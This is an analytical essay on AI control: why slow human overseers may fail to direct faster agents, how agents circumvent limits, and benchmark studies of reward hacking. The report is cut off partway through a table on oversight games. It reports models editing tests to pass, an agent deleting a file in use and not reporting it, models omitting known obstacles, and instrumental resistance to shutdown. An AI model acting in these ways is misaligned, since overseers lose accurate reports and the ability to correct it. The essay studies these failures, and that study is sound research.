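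Zheng and Meister averaged people's information rate over activities such as speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports that they compared this average with the roughly 1.6 billion bits a second that the cones in one eye take in, and that they expected the contrast to upset people. The estimate depends on what counts as the outcome. For example, if a typist notices a colleague's mood while copying a letter, the estimate leaves that information out.

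By the same calculation, a language model that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service, produces about 400 bits per second, or 40 times as much as the typist. That is about 75 words per second, so it would take 18 people, each reading 250 words per minute, to keep up with a single copy.

At 10 bits a second, an overseer can issue at most 36 kilobytes of instructions in an eight-hour day. That is plenty for stopping agents, since a yes or a no takes one bit, but very little for directing thousands of them in detail. Ashby's law therefore limits a slow overseer's ability to direct agents much more than its ability to stop them. A brain implant might not help. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that people may form their next intention more slowly than extra electrodes could transmit it.

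Aguirre's "Control Inversion" illustrates what such a difference might do to an overseer. In its example, a human chief executive runs a rapidly expanding company but lives at one fiftieth of its speed. If the firm never stops work, it completes fifty eight-hour working days during each one of the executive's. A one-hour meeting takes up more than a working week of the firm's time. In the sixteen hours the executive is away overnight, the firm completes another hundred working days. If the firm needs one decision from the executive in each of its days, the executive has less than ten minutes for each, even ignoring the overnight backlog. With ten decisions a day, each gets less than one minute.

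The executive can lose power even if nobody at the firm is seeking it. In Jack Clark's retelling in his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (2025), the staff develop well-meaning ways of working around a boss who is slow and often absent, until the company makes most of its decisions without him. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, found this quite persuasive. The story is persuasive about organisations, where people do work around bottlenecks. It also relies less on premise 3 than most versions of the argument, because the staff's aims have to differ from the executive's only in that they want to get on with the work.

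But the executive is in trouble mainly because the firm keeps running while he thinks. A developer can pause a program, so that it makes no progress while the overseer thinks. An overseer who still has control can therefore close the gap in learning speed more easily than the other gaps, but doing so reduces output. An agent that waits for approval at every step runs at human speed, so by Vinge's economic argument, anyone who lets their agent run without waiting has an advantage. Pausing also doesn't prevent the harm an agent could do between two checks.

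Some writers expect the ratio to become much larger than fifty. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre projects superintelligent systems that run hundreds of times faster than people. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI risk, points out that signals can travel millions of times faster in a computer than in a brain. A computer could therefore do the same computation in a millionth of the time if it had a million times the computing power. That much hardware would be expensive, and its owner might prefer to run a million copies of the system at ordinary speed.

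### Learning from fewer examples

People still learn far more than language models do from a given amount of language. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models in 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The models were therefore trained on over 100,000 times as many words as a child encounters by that age.

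The comparison changes if we count the child's other experience. At a billion bits a second, one eye takes in about 2 × 10^17 bits during 13 years of waking life, roughly a thousand times the size of the models' training text. Most of those bits are repetitive, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, but a child still learns a good deal from them about the things that words refer to. Evolution had also prepared the child's brain before the child heard anything. So the ratio of words probably overstates the human lead, by an unknown amount.

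Training data is also weak evidence of how quickly a finished model can learn something new. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the foundation that Chollet co-founded, is meant to measure this directly. It puts an agent into a series of small games without instructions, so the agent has to learn what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning by acting in the game. People can solve all of the games.

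The scoring formula divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the agent takes to complete the level, then squares the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The formula therefore rewards learning from little experience, as Chollet's definition of intelligence does.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% when the test came out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model on the foundation's standard harness, the common software that passes observations and actions between a model and the games. If Astra had completed every level equally efficiently, that score would mean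 it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline. More likely, it matched people on many levels and did badly on others. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on a second harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing models, but an overseer would have to deal with an agent in its best harness.

At least for small games with clear rules, sceptics can no longer cite this test as evidence that machines learn poorly in unfamiliar surroundings, as they could have six months earlier. But the result doesn't show that machines generally learn from fewer examples than people. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would make the environments less unfamiliar than they look. The score also counts only the model's actions, not the computation it does between them.

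Astra's parameters stayed the same during those games, whatever it learned. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, and the model can then learn only by keeping information in its current context or in written notes. It has to reread those notes each time, unlike a new employee, who gets better at a job over several months. Most widely used systems are still weak at continual learning, which helps overseers because tests of a model with fixed parameters stay informative for longer. An agent that kept learning on the job could acquire a dangerous skill after passing every test, so its overseer would have to keep testing it.

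### Copying and pooling

Machines are far better than humans at sharing what they have learned. Hinton has often made this point in lectures since 2023 by comparing how many bits each can share. A sentence conveys perhaps a hundred bits, while copies of a model with a trillion weights, or parameters, can exchange something like a trillion bits at once.

The sharing works because the copies start out identical. Each copy studies different data and calculates how to change every weight slightly to improve its answers. The copies then average their changes, and all of them apply the average, so each gains part of what the others learned from data it never saw. Developers already train large models this way, by spreading the data over thousands of chips. People can't do it because no two brains have the same wiring, so the strength of a connection in one brain can't be used in another. A teacher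 has to put knowledge into sentences, and the student has to work out from them what to change. At 10 bits a second, passing on a trillion bits would take more than 3,000 years.

The advantage is large, though Hinton's figures exaggerate the practical difference. Most of a trillion bits of weight changes are redundant, and a short sentence such as "those mushrooms are poisonous" can save a life because the listener already knows about mushrooms and poison. But if 10,000 copies each spent a day on different work and pooled the results, they would collect about 27 years of experience in that day. The more their work overlapped, the less they would gain. AISafety.info adds that the computing power needed to train a model is enough to run many copies of it, so a large workforce could exist as soon as training finished.

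At present, pooling what copies learn is mainly an advantage in training, because the copies of a released model don't usually update one another. If they did, and one copy found a way around a limit, all of them could have it by the next update, but a correction could spread just as quickly. A developer who finds a fault in one copy can retrain the model and replace every copy. A bank that catches one clerk stealing has no similar way to correct the others. Pooling therefore speeds up whichever side, model or developer, first learns something useful, as long as the developer decides what goes into the shared weights.

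### Waiting for feedback

Machines get feedback much faster than people do when a computer can check the answer, as it can in games, much of mathematics and some programming. AlphaZero, for example, finished more than a thousand games of chess per second on average. Machines have much less of an advantage when the answer has to come from the physical world or from people. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years can't produce its full results any sooner if a machine designs it.

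The overseer also needs feedback, and usually gets less of it. Sotala writes that practice without feedback doesn't produce expertise, and reproduces psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions whose members perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges are among those who perform well. They face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. The poor performers include parole officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and people who judge lie-detector tests. Their jobs closely resemble overseeing an agent that might be hiding something. An overseer may not learn for years that an approved action was harmful, and may never learn that a blocked one was harmless.

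Sotala also retells a story from the psychologist Gary Klein that shows what someone can learn from enough feedback. A fire lieutenant was fighting what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but the water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He ordered his crew out without knowing why. Moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement they hadn't known about. An experienced overseer might similarly sense that an agent's behaviour was wrong. But the lieutenant had learned from many fires what a normal one was like, and fires don't change. Leading developers now replace their models every few months, so an overseer's sense of what is normal may be out of date before it becomes reliable.

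### Intelligence as choosing the next test

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that waiting for feedback limits how much intelligence can achieve. He gives the example of Archimedes, who was probably as clever as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because nobody had yet made the observations or invented the mathematics it depends on. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A drug developer can choose among about 10^33 possible molecules, but has to make each candidate, test whether it is toxic and then try it on patients.

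Luuk turns this into a model in which intelligence only decides which hypothesis to test next. An agent has a pool of untested hypotheses, and a fraction r of them are productive, meaning that confirming one would improve the agent's abilities. The agent's intelligence is a number b between 0 and 1. With probability b, it picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, and then its chance of getting a productive one is r. Its overall chance of success on each test is therefore

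b + (1 − b)r

The expected number of tests before the next success is one divided by this chance. If every test takes the same time, an agent with intelligence b1 is faster than one with intelligence b2 by the factor

M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

If b1 is 0.9 for a superintelligent agent, b2 is 0.1 for a regular one, and r, the share of hypotheses that are productive, is 0.1, the superintelligent agent succeeds on 91% of its tests and the regular agent on 19%. M, the ratio of these success rates, is then about 4.8. It falls to 1.7 if half of the hypotheses are productive, and to 1 if all of them are, because every choice then succeeds. If only one in a hundred is productive, M rises to 8.3. As r approaches zero, M approaches b1/b2, which is 9. Luuk treats b1/b2 as the upper limit on what superior intelligence can add, however difficult the task.

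He then simulates longer projects, each with 100 real hypotheses, some of which become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. In the digital and physical scenarios below, the agent starts with 10% of the knowledge, and there are nine useless hypotheses for every real one. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. Two of the scenarios add authorisation delays to tests of the ten hypotheses that make the most others testable. These tests take 20 times as long in the digital domain and 5 times as long in the physical one. The easy scenario has no useless hypotheses, and the agent starts with 70% of the knowledge. The table shows how long an agent takes, on average over 100 runs, to make every gain it can.

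| Scenario | Regular agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

If one unit is an hour, the regular agent needs about a year for the physical project and the superintelligent agent needs 41 days. An agent that always chose perfectly would still need 38 days. In the digital domain, the superintelligent agent finishes in less than half a day. Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a sudden takeover based on new physical inventions. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when most hypotheses are useless, but each remaining test in the physical domain is slow. He accepts that digital domains are an exception, and research on AI itself is largely digital.

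Luuk also finds that authorisation delays affect the superintelligent agent most, but this is true only relative to how long each agent would otherwise take. In the digital domain, the delays make the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent, which already spent most of its time on useless tests, 1.6 times as long. But they add 41 units of time to the superintelligent agent's project and 56 to the regular agent's, so the superintelligent agent's lead grows slightly, from 80 units to about 95. For an overseer who wants time to react, the 41 added units matter more than the ratio, and they may amount to very little time if a digital test takes a second.

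Luuk concludes from these results that governments should restrict what agents can do and know rather than limit their intelligence. His figures give some support to the opposite policy, since reducing b from 0.9 to 0.1 slows the agent more than the delays do in both domains. He replies that nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence fast enough in an emergency, and that developers have strong reasons not to build less capable systems. These are sensible practical points, but they don't come from the simulation.

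### What the model leaves out

The ceiling of 9 comes from the choice of 0.1 and 0.9. Luuk also tries agents with b = 0.009 and b = 0.0009, which give ceilings of 100 and 1,000, and the ceiling rises without limit as b2 approaches zero. Nobody has measured b for a person or a superintelligence, so we can't use the formula to show that the gap between them is small. A more useful limit is that, for a fixed pool, M can never exceed 1/r, even if a perfect agent competes with one that chooses at random. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, even the most intelligent agent can be at most ten times as fast as the random one. But in a search through 10^33 molecules, productive choices could be so rare that this limit would hardly restrict anything.

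Luuk acknowledges that the model's strongest assumption is that every test takes the same time regardless of the agent's intelligence. A clever agent might invent a quicker test. Luuk answers that it would first have to validate the new method at the old speed. That is right, but the agent has to do this only once. Suppose it spends 500 units of time validating a method that cuts each test from 100 units to 10. A project of ten tests then takes 600 units instead of 1,000, and a project of a hundred tests takes 1,500 instead of 10,000. The physical bottleneck therefore constrains the agent less on longer projects.

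Simulation can replace some tests. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of many proteins in minutes, where laboratories used to need months or years for each one. It can do this because it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over the previous half-century, which supports Luuk's view that knowledge begins with experiments. But AlphaFold also shows that a machine can learn much more from old experiments than the people who performed them did.

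Luuk counts a hypothesis as knowledge only after a test has confirmed it, but an agent may act without that confirmation. The designers of the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima were so sure of their calculations and their tests of its parts that they never tested a complete bomb before it was used. An agent that could accept a substantial risk of failure might skip many of the tests in Luuk's model and surprise an overseer who expected it to wait for confirmation.

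The agents in the model also test one hypothesis at a time. With r = 0.1, an agent that chose at random but ran 23 tests at once would have a 91% chance of at least one success, the same as the superintelligent agent with a single test. Parallel work therefore makes intelligence matter less and resources matter more, which helps whichever side has more laboratories. It doesn't shorten a sequence in which each step depends on the one before. Ten such steps at 100 units each still take 1,000 units, unless the agent can prepare for later steps before the earlier ones are finished. Luuk adds that running many physical experiments at once requires permissions and equipment, which an overseer can withhold. Digital experiments may need only more computing power.

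A deeper problem is that every agent in the model chooses from the same list of hypotheses. More intelligent agents finish learning sooner, but all the agents end up with about the same abilities. In a rich domain, a more intelligent agent may think of hypotheses that its overseer would never have put on the list. It may also have concepts that the overseer lacks, which let it see that many seemingly separate hypotheses are the same. Luuk acknowledges that his measure of intelligence omits this kind of abstraction. He thinks it would add little, because an agent with b = 0.9 is already nearly as fast as a perfect one. But the perfect agent is perfect only at choosing from the list it has, so the comparison doesn't show how much a better list would help.

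The delays also work in the simulation because agents can do nothing except wait. Luuk accepts that real delays would fail against an agent that got past them before anyone could respond, which he thinks is most likely in purely digital settings, such as financial transfers at machine speed. He therefore recommends requiring a physical step before important actions, such as a person turning a key. The key slows an agent down however fast it learns, unless the agent finds a route that doesn't need the key or persuades someone to turn it.

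## Reaching goals in spite of limits

Circumvention means reaching a goal in a way that defeats the purpose of a limit, either by following only its letter or by escaping it. If an agent is supposed to act only after a person turns a key, it could find a way to act without the key even if it doesn't resent that person. It only has to be good at finding routes to its goal and choose whichever serves the goal best.

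Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to raise profits, and the agent scores each route by the profit it would bring. The route the owner has in mind, better service, scores 6. He also foresees two routes that he would hate, which score 10 and 9, and forbids them. He would hate a fourth route just as much, which scores 8, but he didn't think of it. The bans stop the agent from taking the route that scores 10, so it takes the one that scores 8 instead. The agent has obeyed every rule, but to get better service, the owner would have had to ban every objectionable route that scores more than 6.

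A wider search makes that harder. Suppose the owner has a 90% chance of having listed each objectionable route that would work better than improving service, independently of the others. If the agent finds three such routes, the chance that he has listed them all is 0.9^3, or about 0.73. For ten routes it is about 0.35, and for fifty about 0.005. The same list therefore protects him less as the agent gets better at finding routes, even if its aims never change. He can't simply narrow the search, because some unlisted routes are harmless and better than his own idea, and he wanted a capable agent to find them.

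### Patching the list

Forbidding a loophole may not help for long, as Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains. If programmers add a penalty for the strategy an agent ranks best, the agent will often switch to a very similar one that falls just outside the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned strategy probably had a high value by the agent's own measure, and that a close variant is likely to share whatever gave it that value. Firms often do something similar when a new law bans a profitable practice.

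Arbital's main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. Once it understands the world better, it considers giving people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it plans to invent a new one. They penalise forcing drugs on people, and it plans an advertising campaign for heroin. After another patch it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it has become too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

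After each patch, the AI behaves well because it hasn't yet found another route to its goal, but its programmers see the same behaviour they would see if they had fixed its aims. Good behaviour at one level of ability is therefore weak evidence of how the AI will behave at the next.

The problem recurs only under three conditions. The agent must choose strategies by their consequences, or by some other search that would find a substitute. The domain must be rich, unlike noughts and crosses, where a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. And the overseer must be unable to state precisely what it values. Programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning, because they can specify checkmate completely.

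In the discussion below the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted this reasoning but thought it counted mainly against one design, an AI that maximises an explicit goal minus some ad hoc penalties. He thought that design was so clearly doomed that he doubted anyone would build it. The entry's author replied that he would bet on the alternatives also turning out to maximise something over a rich domain. Today's developers do something in between. They reward the system for scoring well on tasks, without writing a goal into it, and then train away the faults they notice.

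Arbital advises letting an agent act only within categories that people have approved, instead of allowing everything they have not banned. The shop's agent would then take the route worth 6. The owner would lose any harmless route worth 7 that he hadn't thought to approve, unless the agent could suggest it and wait for his answer.

### Measures and contracts

Goodhart's law describes a similar failure, in which a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target. The law generalizes a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control.

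The errors determine how much less reliable the top score becomes in a wider search. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best estimate of a plan's true value is then half its score. If an agent picks the highest-scoring of ten plans, the score averages about 2.2 and the true value about 1.1. If it picks from a million plans, the averages are about 6.9 and 3.4. The gap between score and true value has tripled, but the overseer is still much better off with the wider search.

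That changes if the largest errors are far bigger than the largest true values. An agent that can alter the sales records can reach any score without selling anything, and the highest-scoring of a million plans will then almost certainly be one that alters the records. When the measure is a person's approval, the errors include persuasive but wrong answers. So a more capable agent serves its overseer worse when its wider search finds big errors faster than it finds good plans, but Goodhart's law doesn't imply that this always happens.

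Economists would call the owner's list an incomplete contract, one that doesn't settle what the parties must do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything, and some terms would cost too much to write down or be impossible for a court to check. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it therefore matters who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The owner gives the agent that right by listing only what is banned, but keeps it by listing what is permitted.

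In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared the reward that developers specify for an AI to an incomplete contract. They argued that contracts between people work despite their gaps partly because the law and shared norms fill many of them. A removal man whose contract mentions only speed will still walk round a vase in his path. To do the same, an artificial agent would have to know such norms and give them weight.

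### Ability and tendency

Knowing the norms no longer seems to be the main difficulty. Arbital's entry, written before large language models, predicted that programmers would have great trouble conveying which strategies they meant to exclude. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since caught leading models exploiting bugs in its scoring code, a form of reward hacking. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models showed awareness that users didn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked, but used them anyway.

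An agent's ability to get around a limit is therefore different from its tendency to do so. Suppose the shop's agent subtracts 5 from the score of any route that it expects the owner to object to. The two forbidden routes fall to 5 and 4, the unlisted one falls to 3, and the agent chooses better service. It can still find the loophole, but has no reason to use it. Premise 2 claims only that a more intelligent agent will have more of this ability, which is almost certainly true. The tendency depends on the agent's aims and training, so at this point the argument for loss of control depends on premise 3, that those aims differ from the overseer's.

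A small difference may be enough. If a wider search finds an objectionable route worth 12, subtracting 5 for the agent's reluctance leaves 7, and the agent takes it. A fixed reluctance that was adequate for a weak agent can therefore fail in a stronger one that finds more valuable objectionable routes. The reluctance would have to grow with the value of the route, or the agent would have to refuse such routes whatever they were worth. In either case, the agent would have to recognise objectionable routes, including new ones.

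There is some evidence that models can recognise new loopholes if they know what a rule is for. In a customer-service test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found an unforeseen way to help a customer make a change that the company's policy was supposed to prevent. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic reported that the model stopped doing this when the policy made clear that it was meant to block every path to such a change. The model had no hostile aim in circumventing the policy, since it was trying to help the customer. Anthropic praised the behaviour as creative problem solving, but granted that the same cleverness could count as reward hacking elsewhere. Whether it does depends on what the company wanted, which the original policy had not made clear.

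Training can also create a tendency to exploit loopholes. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a model trained by rewarding success may settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. If a thousand training tasks contain loopholes and the model earns rewards by exploiting them, the developers have in effect taught it to look for them.

### Instrumental convergence

Some writers think that an agent's aims hardly matter, because almost any aim would give it reason to resist the limits its overseer cares about most. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. For example, an agent that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to make paperclips will both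 usually achieve less if someone switches them off.

The thesis doesn't cover every capable program. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests that an agent would resist its off switch only if it knew it was a computer with one and chose its actions by tracing their consequences across many fields. A chess program lacks both properties, however well it plays.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, states part of the argument mathematically. In the simplest version, shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on can lead to any of nine others. If each of the ten outcomes has a random value, shutdown is the best one for only 10% of goals, and a perfectly rational agent stays on for the other 90%.

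But developers don't pick goals at random. They can train an agent to rate stopping on request very highly, and counting possible goals doesn't show how often that training would fail. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that the thesis is weak even for random goals. He finds that agents with random goals would lean towards options that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open later. He finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

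Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made a different objection in 2019. They argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. That is probably true, but the thesis doesn't depend on such an urge. The malaria agent would guard its power supply because it needs power to help its patients.

Limited goals are a more promising answer. Suppose the shop's agent stops searching as soon as it finds a route worth at least 6. It won't seek out the route worth 8, but it will still take that route if it finds it first. An agent with a limited goal may also keep seeking more control if it tries to be as certain as possible of achieving that goal. For example, an agent that is 99% sure of delivering one cup of tea might take control of the kitchen to be 99.9% sure. Its effort therefore has to be limited too, for example by a deadline or a penalty for every extra action.

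If developers could reliably give agents limited goals of this kind, or a strong enough respect for their overseers' wishes, most of the pressure would disappear. Instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect pressure when developers fail, but we can't infer from it how often they will fail, because that depends on training.

### How often models exploit flawed tasks

One way to measure the tendency is to set tasks that nobody can complete honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, if a correct program should return 2, the altered test might require 3. They told the models to put the instructions first, so any model that passed the tests must have cheated.

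GPT-5, the model with the best scores on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks that involved repairing large programs and on 54% of another. It cheated on only 2.9% of one set of shorter problems. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The benchmark counts only successful cheating, so it misses weak models that try to cheat and fail. Some of the increase may therefore reflect greater ability to cheat rather than a greater tendency to try.

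Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on the shorter problems than on the larger programs. On the shorter problems, every version of the instructions forbade editing the tests, and the strictest also told models to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The strictest version cut GPT-5's cheating on one set from 92% to 1%, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On the larger programs, strict wording cut GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%.

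Letting models flag the task for a person and stop reduced cheating more there. GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In the shop, this would be like adding an honest option that the agent rates above the loophole. Locking the tests against changes worked well on models that mostly cheated by editing them, but it left other ways to cheat, as one would expect from the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy.

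Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
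|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 40 hours for the first and 13 to 11,400 hours for the second. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes from whether a score is meant to measure what a model can do or what it does within the rules.

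Stronger models don't always cheat more. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When instructed not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

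The widest comparison comes from the security company Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker in December 2026. The company tested each model in 25 scenarios and repeated every variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The tasks were ordinary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

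| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These are all recent models, yet their rates differ by a factor of nearly 80. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates in the full ranking. Developers' training choices therefore probably matter a great deal, and greater ability doesn't by itself make a model more likely to cheat. This is good evidence that premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2.

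It is weaker evidence that the best models are safe. Their developers may have trained them on similar scenarios, and an agent that cheated on 0.8% of its tasks in ordinary use would still cheat on 8,000 tasks in a million. METR gives another reason for caution. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because people had noticed it, and said it might worry more about a later model that showed much less.

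Developers' own reports are mixed too. According to OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about. In 2026, several developers' agents also acted outside their authorised test environments.

### Training against known failures

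If the tendency depends on training, developers may be able to train it away, perhaps with help from AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic by having automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in other models, including reward hacking, deception and power seeking. Each researcher proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the scores and tried again, for up to two days. The target models were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

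The best methods reduced all ten failures. To check that a method had changed a model's behaviour and not just its scores, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the automated researchers. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the automated researchers optimised a single benchmark instead of several, their results didn't generalise. Goodhart's law would predict this, since a method that exploits the errors in one measure is less likely to exploit those in four others.

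In a follow-up experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly below Opus 4.8 on a general index of capability, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So a slightly weaker system can do much to correct a stronger one, at least when the stronger one isn't resisting and the failures and how to measure them are known in advance.

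The complete system also reduced sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) without eliminating it. In two runs, it closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is where reward hacking often starts. They checked for lost ability only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The automated methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, but the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

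Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers themselves cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and excluded those attempts. In most of the 39, the researchers resubmitted unchanged work to try to get a higher score by chance, which amounts to searching for errors in the measure.

The more serious restriction is that people had already described all ten failures and could measure them. The benchmarks therefore resemble the shop owner's list, although the hidden tests suggest that training on the benchmarks also affects some behaviour that isn't listed. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the automated researchers have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of systems from those of earlier ones, which would help only if the new failures resembled the old ones.

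## What an advantage is worth in a contest

An agent that finds a way around a limit still has to make it work, and better players sometimes lose. How much an advantage in ability helps depends on the contest, each side's resources and how often the two sides meet.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure leads with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating that rises after good results and falls after bad ones. A player whose rating is d points above an opponent's has an expected score of

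E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players can each expect 0.50. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

The formula never reaches 1, so the weaker side always has a chance, which is a risk for an overseer who is ahead. Ignoring draws, an overseer who leads by 400 points loses one contest in eleven on average. If the agent can try ten times and needs to succeed only once, its chance is 1 − (10/11)^10, or about 61%. To have a 99% chance of winning a thousand contests in a row, the overseer would need a lead of about 2,000 points. These calculations again assume that the contests are independent.

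An Elo rating also describes results only in the game that produced it, so a chess champion may be hopeless at poker. Measuring how much a lead helps in oversight therefore requires results from contests of oversight.

### Four games of oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with language models. In each of their games, a Guard tries to maintain oversight and a Houdini tries to defeat it. The researchers played many models against one another in both roles and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. They compared these ratings with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a proxy for general intelligence. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer.

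They expected a curve with two plateaus. Below some general rating g₁, a model is too weak to play, and a little more ability makes no difference. Between g₁ and a higher rating g₂, its rating in the game rises in a straight line:

game rating = starting level + α(g − g₁)

The slope α is the number of game points gained for each additional point of general ability. Above g₂, the model has learned everything that helps it score in the game, so further ability adds no points.

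A counting game shows why the upper plateau exists. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can't lose, because the opponent must stop somewhere from 17 to 20. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 safe, so the first player wins by saying 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. When Engels and colleagues had models write programs to play this game, the programs' ratings roughly followed the predicted curve and levelled off once models had found the winning rule, at which point even a superintelligence would have no advantage over them.

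The games meant to resemble oversight were harder. The table shows how each side's performance changed as models became more capable, and how often the Guard's side would succeed against a Houdini rated 400 Arena points higher.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret opponent among them | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
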